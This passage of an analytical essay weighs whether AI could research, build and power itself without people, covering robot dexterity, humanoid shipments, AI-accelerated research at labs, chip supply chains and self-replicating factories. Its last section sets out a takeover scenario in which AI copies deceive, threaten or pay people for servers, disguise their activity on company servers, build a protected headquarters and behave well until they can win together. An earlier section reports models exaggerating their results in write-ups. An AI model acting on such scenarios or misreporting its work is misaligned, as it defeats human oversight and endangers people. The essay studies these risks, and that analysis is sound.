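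Good evidence supports Cotra's view that software matters a great deal. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared several ways of controlling the same two-armed robot. On the harder of two object-selection tests, Astra succeeded 90% of the time, against 30% for conventional control software. But when Astra could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier test. Each attempt with Astra controlling the robot directly cost about $5, which would be expensive for moving objects around a warehouse.

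The best broad result comes from Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a real two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate as 41.2%. GPT-6 Astra had scored 19.6% two months earlier. With about 480 attempts for each model, luck does not plausibly explain the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done on the test before. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. XDOF expects that models will soon do too well for the test to distinguish between them.

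These are impressive results for a model that is not a specialised robot controller. However, they come from set tasks at a workstation, and a stricter test of unfamiliar work would also change the surroundings. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes such a test with a simulated humanoid. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It must then do the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. This is hard partly because facts are easier to record in written notes than skills are.

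A worker's job also consists of many tasks. A robot with a 41% chance of success at each task would complete three in a row about 7% of the time without retries. Even a robot that gets 99% of its movements right will make 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements, as Rachman and colleagues point out. In the early warehouse robots that Knuhtsen and colleagues studied, about 40% of failed picks needed a person, and recovery took around six minutes on average. At those rates, about 40 of the 100 mistakes would need a person, stopping the line for about four hours a day.

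### The argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks makes the most detailed case that today's humanoids lack something basic. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were training humanoids largely on videos of people doing manual tasks. They hoped to repeat what had happened with speech, images and text, where neural networks learned from huge amounts of data and overtook methods designed by hand.

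Brooks argues that those successes relied on more human design than people remember. Speech recognition systems used methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve the parts of a sound that listeners need. Image recognition networks had a structure borrowed from animal vision. Language models learned from writing, in which people had already broken language into symbols. In each case, people knew how to record and transmit the right information before the network began learning. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so a video of hands at work leaves out much of the information the worker is using.

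Brooks argues that robots will need better touch sensing than anyone has yet built. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 low-threshold touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. His evidence includes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks also says that no one has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, where two-fingered grippers and suction cups still dominate.

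The match experiment also partly supports his opponents. The woman still lit the match by using her eyes, the feeling in the rest of her hand and her sense of the force in her muscles. Other information can therefore partly replace touch at the fingertips, though the task takes longer. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, raised a similar point. Self-driving cars make up for what their cameras miss with lidar and radar, which measure distance with laser light and radio waves, and a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. According to a profile of Brooks in the Deccan Herald, researchers could also put touch sensors on robots or use the data that a robot records while a person operates it remotely. It is not clear whether such methods will be cheap enough.

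Pras Velagapudi, the technology chief of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told the same profile's author that a general-purpose robot does not need human-level dexterity to be valuable. That is probably right, and Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines with bigger knobs. To be self-sufficient, though, AI would also need other machines that could do the remaining tasks.

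The 2026 results do not settle the argument. Brooks had already accepted that robots could fold cloth without touch, because a pinching grip and precision of one to three centimetres are good enough, so the unfolded T-shirt is weak evidence against him. He would also expect a failure like the one with the puzzle piece. But GPT-6.2 Astra improved on a task that required gripping something without crushing it, and Google's system tied knots and sealed a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand. Software is getting more out of present hardware than the essay suggests.

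Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual work within decades. He is less pessimistic about hands alone, and predicts that dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. A good hand would remove one of Lee's objections, but the robot would still have to be durable.

### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

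Shipments of humanoid robots are growing rapidly. Companies shipped about 2,500 in 2024, according to Rachman and colleagues, and over 18,000 in 2025, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, which brought the total for the year to over 38,000, according to a Russian news report (ПРАЙМ, *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч*, 2026).

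Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100, over 22,000, and over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. For the whole year, Counterpoint expected more than 50,000, while Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000. All the counts show shipments rising, and the annual total has probably at least doubled.

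Few of these robots are replacing workers in the supply chain for AI. In the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). About 19% went to service and guide work, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Manufacturing, warehouses and logistics together received about 4,000 robots, compared with some 5 million industrial robots already in use.

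Factory use is rising, however. UBTECH sells mainly to carmakers and electronics manufacturers, and its share of shipments rose from 4.4% in the first half to 19.8% in the third quarter. That would be more than 3,000 robots in three months. But ПРАЙМ describes services as the new source of growth, with progress in shops, theme parks and public transport. Greeting visitors at a theme park brings a robot's maker revenue and experience, but it is little evidence that the robot could repair a transformer.

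### From thousands to millions

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Simple arithmetic gives a similar estimate. Increasing production from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 13 years if production doubles annually.

Going from 50,000 robots a year to 100 million would take 11 doublings. IDC forecasts shipments of over 510,000 a year by 2030, which is slightly less than one doubling a year from 2025. If production then doubled every year, it would pass 100 million a year around 2038. Counterpoint forecasts that production will triple in 2026, and at that pace the increase from 50,000 to 100 million would take only about seven years. But tripling production is much easier when the whole industry makes fewer robots in a year than a large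 car factory makes cars.

Cotra and Lee may disagree less about how fast robot production could grow than about when to start counting. Cotra says they disagree about whether a trend has begun because they disagree about whether existing humanoids count. Someone who thinks existing humanoids are good enough can project growth from today, while someone who agrees with Lee has to wait for a better robot.

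Production figures also don't show how many robots are still working. A fleet that stays the same size needs yearly replacements equal to its size divided by a robot's working life in years. A fleet of 10 million robots needs a million replacements a year if each robot lasts ten years, and about 520 million if each lasts a week.

| Working life of a robot | Replacements a year for a fleet of 10 million | Fleet that 50,000 new robots a year can maintain |
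|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 1 year | 10 million | 50,000 |
| 1 month | 120 million | about 4,200 |
| 1 week | about 520 million | about 960 |

Durability can therefore matter more than several years of production growth. Extending a robot's life from one week to ten years would enlarge the fleet as much as doubling production nine times. Lee remarks that if AI needed only 1,000 humanoid bodies, it could tolerate robots that broke down every week. Replacing them would take about 52,000 robots a year, roughly what Counterpoint expected the whole industry to ship in 2026.

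The figure of 520 million assumes that a broken robot is scrapped. In Lee's example, an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory. If another robot could replace the motor on the spot in an hour, a fleet of 10 million would need 520 million hours of repair work a year. That is the work of 260,000 people on ordinary full-time hours, or of far fewer robots working around the clock. The fleet would still need half a billion motors a year, but far fewer new robots. Robots' ability to repair each other may therefore matter as much as how often they break, but such repairs require the dexterity that Brooks says robots lack.

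### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee both named things to watch over the following two or three years. Cotra wants to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how quickly companies are making humanoids. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the problem would be cost, which tends to fall with experience, rather than not knowing how to build one. She would expect the robot route to self-sufficiency to take longer if general-purpose robot software made no progress. The rise from 19.6% to 41.2% on Ember-0 suggests that this software is improving.

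Lee would watch how many humanoids there are and what they can do, but above all what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". Shipments in 2026 count against him on that test. But he was thinking of robots that employers could drop into a growing share of jobs, and most current humanoids give performances, collect data or serve the public. Shipment counts also don't include repair costs.

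If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, Lee and Cotra would draw different conclusions. Lee would take it as a sign that specialised machines still needed people beside them. Cotra would count any machine that took over a step in AI production, whatever its shape. She wants someone to map all the steps, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and track that number over time.

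## Could AI be researched, built and powered without human work?

Farmers in rich countries have a machine for nearly every job, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve. Cotra (2026) uses this example in *Six milestones for AI automation* to distinguish how much machines help people from how much they could produce alone. She defines three stages of automation that apply to any sector of the economy.

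A sector reaches adequacy when its machines could produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would cut output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Let *Y* be a sector's present output, *P* what people could produce without AI, and *M* what AI and machines could produce without people. If *Y* is 100 and *P* is 40, the conditions are as follows.

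| Stage | Condition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *M* is above zero | *M* could be 1 |
| Parity | *M* is greater than *P* | *M* must exceed 40 |
| Supremacy | *M* is greater than *Y* | *M* must exceed 100 |

The losses from removing people and from removing machines can add up to more than 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Cotra thinks farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people. Chess is an example of supremacy, because a person paired with a chess program adds nothing, though they can still draw against another program by following all of their own program's advice. Cotra wrote in April 2026 that removing people would still cut output to zero in every major sector of the economy.

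She applies the stages to AI research (designing, training and testing models) and to AI production (the physical work of making and running AI). She expects these two to set the pace for other sectors. Automated research could produce AI that needs far fewer examples to learn new skills, including those of miners, electricians and chip engineers.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed outside evidence on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's investigators spent 11 weeks at the company, working the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave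 METR free use of its models but did not pay METR.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

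Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so readers have to take METR's word on the cause. Even the acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the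 old rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for its finding.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

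### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Companies improve models by using more computing power and by finding better methods. A method that gets the same result from half the computing power counts as a doubling. Multiplying computing power by the gains from better methods gives "effective compute", a proxy for a model's overall capability. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must supply all the extra growth in effective compute.

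*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that computing power for the largest training runs had been growing 4.5 times a year, while better training methods added a factor of 3 and improvements after the main training run another 3. Together, these multiplied effective compute by about 40 a year. Doubling that rate means making two years' gains in one, a factor of about 1,640. If computing power still grows 4.5 times a year, methods have to supply a factor of about 364 instead of 9. That requires methods to improve about 2.7 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

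Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so with a fixed amount of computing, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Discovering methods at two to three times the rate then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. She guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold, as if each lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is better than having ten times as many colleagues.

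Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. I wouldn't rely on that agreement, because her estimate depends heavily on an assumption nobody has measured well.

Finding methods 2.5 times as fast takes about 3.7 times as much labour if labour accounts for 70% of discovery and experiments for 30%, but about 21 times as much if those shares are reversed. A large speed-up also shows only how much Anthropic would lose without its AI. To reach adequacy or parity, the AI has to make progress without the researchers.

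### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

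Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview covered by The News International in late November, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two accounts can both be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI might do a growing share of the work just to keep progress at its old rate. But Kavukcuoglu's general remark is weaker evidence than the October account, which was supported by measurements.

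OpenAI's statements from July are similarly mixed. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that neither model had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page card does not mention Sol's work on Luna, which OpenAI had advertised as saving researchers several weeks.

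Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Those few decisions can still matter a great deal, because choosing the wrong research question can waste the experiments that follow.

### What agents do when people leave them to it

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could make those decisions. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. The researchers who had written the two papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers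 as conference reviewers would.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. This surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

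The papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Kirgis and colleagues mainly blame the agents' poor judgement. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human authors, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also broke simple rules, such as the conference's nine-page limit.

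The agents made little use of good criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, and a reviewer built into the test never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never rethought the study. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might train agents to do better research by rewarding work that such reviewers rate highly. But since both papers were bad, the test can't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

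Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably does not explain them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar result with a task that software can score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether AI can invent such a method.

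Prime Intellect, a company that develops tools for training AI, gave agents a task that rewards many small improvements and cut off their internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. But the models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results. If judgement varies that much between models, later models may well have better judgement.

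### The stage that AI research has reached

These failures are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, where an agent can try a change, check the score and keep whatever helps. People can choose the targets and leave agents to improve the scores. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improvement against a known score. If most of it is improvement against a known score, agents could make a lot of progress without the judgement they lacked in the test.

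Adequacy requires only that AI make some progress without people, and AI research may already meet that standard. In April, Cotra thought that agents left alone would get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been shocked to learn that the milestone had passed. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code for years might advance the field a little. It would be hard to tell whether AI had reached this point, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

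Parity is much further from what anyone has demonstrated. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, or 60% of today's pace. To reach parity, agents working without people, and choosing for themselves what to try next, would have to sustain more than 60% of today's pace. Cotra's definition of fully automated research is stricter, requiring that progress slow by less than 25% if the leading company dismissed its whole technical staff.

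Automated research could also continue for some time without automated production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability was growing about 25 times a year. Efficiency gains contributed a factor of 10 and additional hardware a factor of 2.5. Without new chips, the number of AI systems could therefore keep growing until the efficiency gains ran out or the existing chips wore out.

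### One chip, from quartz to the power supply

A chip begins as quartz. Refiners heat the quartz with carbon to get silicon, turn the silicon into a gas, purify it and deposit it as an extremely pure solid. Wafer makers melt this in a quartz crucible, slowly pull out a single large crystal, saw it into thin discs and polish them. Machines control the temperature and the pulling, but people still blast the rock, maintain crushers and furnaces, and replace crucibles, which wear out after one or a few crystals.

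Much of the quartz pure enough for these crucibles comes from around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene halted production there in September 2024, and people worked for weeks to restore power and transport before the mining companies were running normally. Without people, an AI would need robots that could handle both ordinary mining and that kind of emergency.

The wafer then spends about three months in a chip factory, or fab, where roughly a thousand steps add, pattern and remove thin layers. This is probably the most automated stage of the supply chain. In a modern fab, people seldom touch a wafer. Sealed boxes of wafers travel along overhead rails, and software decides which machine each box goes to next.

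Lithography machines print the circuit patterns on chips. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, which they make by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds them. They run by themselves for long stretches, but people install and clean them, replace worn parts and work out why a batch of chips has too many defects. ASML expected that 250 engineers would need six months to assemble the first machine of its newest type at the customer's site.

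In his conversation with Cotra, Lee, who says he does not know the industry well, guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines. This fits how the factories work. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, still had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024, many of them engineers. Cotra and Lee had no figure for how much of the physical work in its factories is automated.

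After a wafer leaves the fab, packaging machines cut it into chips, place each processor next to stacks of memory and connect the two with great precision. People supply materials, set up the machines for new products and clear faults. Other factories mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks. One of Nvidia's racks from 2024 joins 72 processors with more than 5,000 copper cables and weighs well over a tonne. People still do much of the assembly, and others deliver the racks and connect them to power and cooling.

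Building a large data centre takes thousands of construction workers, but running one takes far fewer. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors. Only three incidents needed significant manual work. Software could set aside a faulty processor and continue training, but could not replace it. Processor and memory faults caused about half of the interruptions. If every such fault had permanently disabled a different processor, Meta would have lost about 9% of the processors a year.

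Power stations and solar farms also need few people to run but many more to repair. Crews overhaul turbines and rebuild lines after storms. Making large transformers is particularly hard to automate because factories build many of them to order and workers wind much of the copper by hand.

Each link therefore has machines that can run alone for hours or days, but no link can do without people for long, so AI production has not reached adequacy. A fab might come close if someone else kept supplying its power, chemicals and spare parts, but adequacy for production as a whole requires the suppliers to work without people too.

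Collier, the interviewer, asked Cotra about those suppliers. A chipmaker has a strong reason to automate its fab, but the maker of a minor component may have much less. Cotra's main answer is general-purpose robots. In Planned Obsolescence, she adds that AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate. That seems realistic for a few important suppliers but much harder for thousands of small ones.

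### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run the factories. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because it would lack the tacit knowledge of thousands of people in Taiwan. This is knowledge they use but have not written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

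Chipmakers' practices suggest that Lee has a point. Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel has long tried to duplicate its existing fabs in minute detail when it builds new ones, because small differences can ruin chips in ways that engineers struggle to explain. In 2023 TSMC delayed production at its first fab in Arizona, citing a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. But with experts there to teach, the knowledge took only a few years to transfer. In October 2024 a TSMC executive said that early production in Arizona was yielding a higher share of usable chips than similar plants in Taiwan.

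One of Cotra's two replies to Lee is that companies will already have trained AI on the work, because automating it is profitable. They could use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The reply works well for Lee's own example, because machine settings are among the easiest things to record. It is less convincing for a technician who notices an odd vibration and remembers what it meant last time. A company would have to capture that knowledge while the technician was still there.

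Lee also questions whether replacing a fab's workers would be profitable. It would save their salaries, but he doubts that the fab would run dramatically faster. Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but wonders whether the real obstacle to building them is expertise that is hard to write down. If so, companies have even more reason to find a way to record it.

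Cotra's other reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what it didn't know. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. But trial and error takes time. If a wafer takes three months to make, and each change depends on seeing the last finished chip, forty changes would take ten years, however fast the AI could think. Engineers save time by testing a few steps at a time and running many variations at once, and AI could do the same. It would also need better judgement than the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test, which gave up on promising ideas after weak experiments.

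Lee's objection is therefore strong if the experts are gone before AI has learned their work, but much weaker if AI has worked beside them for years. Cotra expects the latter, since her forecast assumes that companies automate the physical work and the software at the same time.

### Closure

An AI that knew how to do every job would still need a supply of physical parts. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a machine that could copy itself. A constructor would build whatever a set of instructions described, a copier would duplicate the instructions, and a controller would run both and give the new machine the copied instructions. In one version, the machine was surrounded by ready-made components, which left open where those components would come from.

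In 1980, participants in a NASA summer study designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon from a starting package of about 100 tonnes. They discussed its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and labour that it would supply. For full closure, it would have to make every kind of part it used, in large enough numbers and fast enough. They thought it could make most of its own mass fairly early, while Earth sent light items that were hard to make, such as microelectronics, which are the parts that matter most for AI.

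Measuring closure by weight can therefore be misleading. A 60-kilogram robot with 60 grams of imported chips is 99.9% closed by weight, but it doesn't work without those chips. Counting parts has a similar problem. A system of 10,000 parts with 99.9% closure still needs ten parts from outside. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines each have more than 100,000 parts, so at 99.9% closure, each would still need about 100 from outside.

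Stockpiling the missing parts is of limited help if AI keeps doubling its machines. Suppose that AI starts with 1,000 machines and has enough imported parts for another million. If nothing wears out, the number of machines can double almost ten times before the parts run out. Twice as many parts would allow only one more doubling. While people are willing to sell the parts, AI can buy them, so it can grow alongside people without making every part itself.

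In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, tried to list everything AI would need to survive physically on its own. With ChatGPT's help, he listed 21 technologies, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, resource acquisition, self-replication and, less obviously, ethical judgement. He then had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate how hard each would be with close human support, with remote support, and with no support on Earth or in space. The scale ran from 1, for problems people could solve within a few years, to 5, for those that might take over a century.

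In four of the five runs, every technology became harder to develop with less human help, and self-replication was among the hardest. Two of those runs gave estimates of a century or more for AI to develop many of the technologies alone on Earth, while the other two gave estimates of several decades to a century for most of them. The fifth run, with Gemini, reversed the pattern and rated the technologies easiest for AI working alone in space.

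The ratings deserve very little trust, because they come from language models of about 2023 and two runs of the same model gave opposite answers. Yamakawa also warns readers not to trust them much. The list is more useful than the ratings because it includes mundane but necessary tasks, such as moving materials and predicting when equipment will fail. The ratings also leave out Yamakawa's good point that research on learning software gets faster as computers improve, while research on hardware still has to wait for physical experiments.

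### Building faster than machines wear out

Full closure would let machines replace themselves, but they would multiply only if they built new ones faster than the old ones wore out. Let *b* be the number of new machines that each existing machine builds in a year, and *d* the share of machines lost in a year. After *t* years, the stock is

starting stock × e^((*b* − *d*) × *t*)

When *b* is larger than *d*, the stock doubles every 0.693 / (*b* − *d*) years.

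| Built per machine a year | Lost per machine a year | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | doubles in about 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | doubles in about 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | stays the same |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | halves in about 7 years |

The robots would also have to run power stations, data centres and mines. If each could build 0.5 robots a year by doing nothing else, and 30% wore out each year, their number would stop growing once they spent 40% of their time on that other work. Even if robots doubled every 3.5 years, AI couldn't grow at that rate if fabs or lithography machines took longer to double.

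Growth with human help is currently much faster than that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth in computing hardware for running AI at very roughly 2.5 times a year, or a doubling about every nine months. A machine-only system that doubled every 3.5 years would easily pass adequacy but remain far short of parity, so an AI that wanted to grow quickly would do better to keep people working.

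## Would all three capabilities be enough to defeat human resistance?

Even if AI systems had all three capabilities, wanted control and worked together to get it, people would still have armies, nuclear weapons and many factories. The outcome would depend on how many AI systems there were, how much they could build, and how much military force they could take over or neutralise before people stopped them.

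### How many copies there could be

The best-known argument that AI could defeat humanity is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published in Cold Takes in 2022 by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argues that AI no cleverer than people could win by numbers, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that could outwit everyone and invent overpowering weapons. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first such model could use the same computing power to run an enormous number of copies.

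He takes his framework from an older forecast by Cotra. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations. Each copy can do anything a person working remotely can do, and needs 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training would therefore pay for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

of work. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, which is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to multiply further by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to run on less of it.

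The training figure is the most outdated input. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, but the largest training runs of 2025 probably used less than 10^27 operations. The computing power needed to run each copy is also uncertain, and he chose a figure about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. The number of copies depends heavily on both figures.

| Operations to train | Operations a second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
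|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 317,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^15 | 32,000 |

Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give even more copies than his, because they assume training costs more. By the same reasoning, if human-level AI comes sooner and costs less to train, its maker can run fewer copies at first. A population of 317,000 is the size of a very large company's staff and could not outnumber an army.

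The number of copies might not stay that small for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated growth of about 25 times a year, and at that rate 317,000 copies would become 317 million in a little over two years. The newer inputs therefore imply that people would have more time to react, but they don't refute the argument.

Counting copies as if they were people is also misleading. Copies work faster than people but tend to share mistakes, so a large group of them could all be wrong at once. For example, a false assumption spread among the agents attacking Hugging Face.

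### From copies to weapons

The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would begin on servers that people could switch off, so they would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers, do research and build robots or weapons. He suggests that they might deceive, threaten or pay people to rent land and servers in their own names. They might also use security flaws to make a company's servers appear to be doing their assigned work. If they already operated a country's drones, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

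The headquarters would then make money, buy more computing power and build more factories. It could eventually become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. AI systems elsewhere would mostly behave well until they saw a chance to win together.

Karnofsky thinks the danger would remain even if people deliberately ran very few human-level AIs. The world would have plenty of hardware that could run more of them, so a single AI that broke into enough servers could make many copies of itself with little competition.

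It is fairly plausible that the copies could earn money, because companies already pay for AI labour. They would probably earn less than Karnofsky suggests when he compares them with highly paid scientists and traders, since millions of new workers offering the same service would push its price down. Getting a protected site is the weakest step. Karnofsky thinks a large AI population would probably find a way to get one, but his evidence is a list of possibilities. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face still ran on OpenAI's computers.

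Robots and automated production would help overcome human resistance. An AI that already ran a mine and a factory would not have to persuade anyone to build them. But their owner could still send in the police, and the AI would need some way to keep them out.

### What an automated economy could win

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra makes a stronger claim about a later stage, when AI has reached supremacy in AI production, meaning that output would rise if people left. She argues that AI would then also win practically any physical contest, because AI and robots would have had to master everything from mining to chemistry to get that far. Her examples are goals whose success an alien could judge, such as sending something into space, generating energy or blowing something up, and she argues that human help would only hinder AI in achieving them.

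Her argument is convincing for that stage, because much of war consists of such tasks. But Smith's bet requires only that AI can make more AI without human labour, which it can do once it reaches adequacy. All three of Smith's conditions could therefore hold while people can still produce 40 times as much as the machines, as in the earlier example of adequacy.

If human output stayed the same, the machines' output would have to double a little over five times to catch up. That would take about nine years if it doubled every 1.7 years, and almost 19 years if it doubled every 3.5 years. Even at the nine-month doubling that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated for AI hardware, a rate that depends on human help, it would take four years. For the machines to catch up, people would have to leave a hostile machine economy alone all that time.

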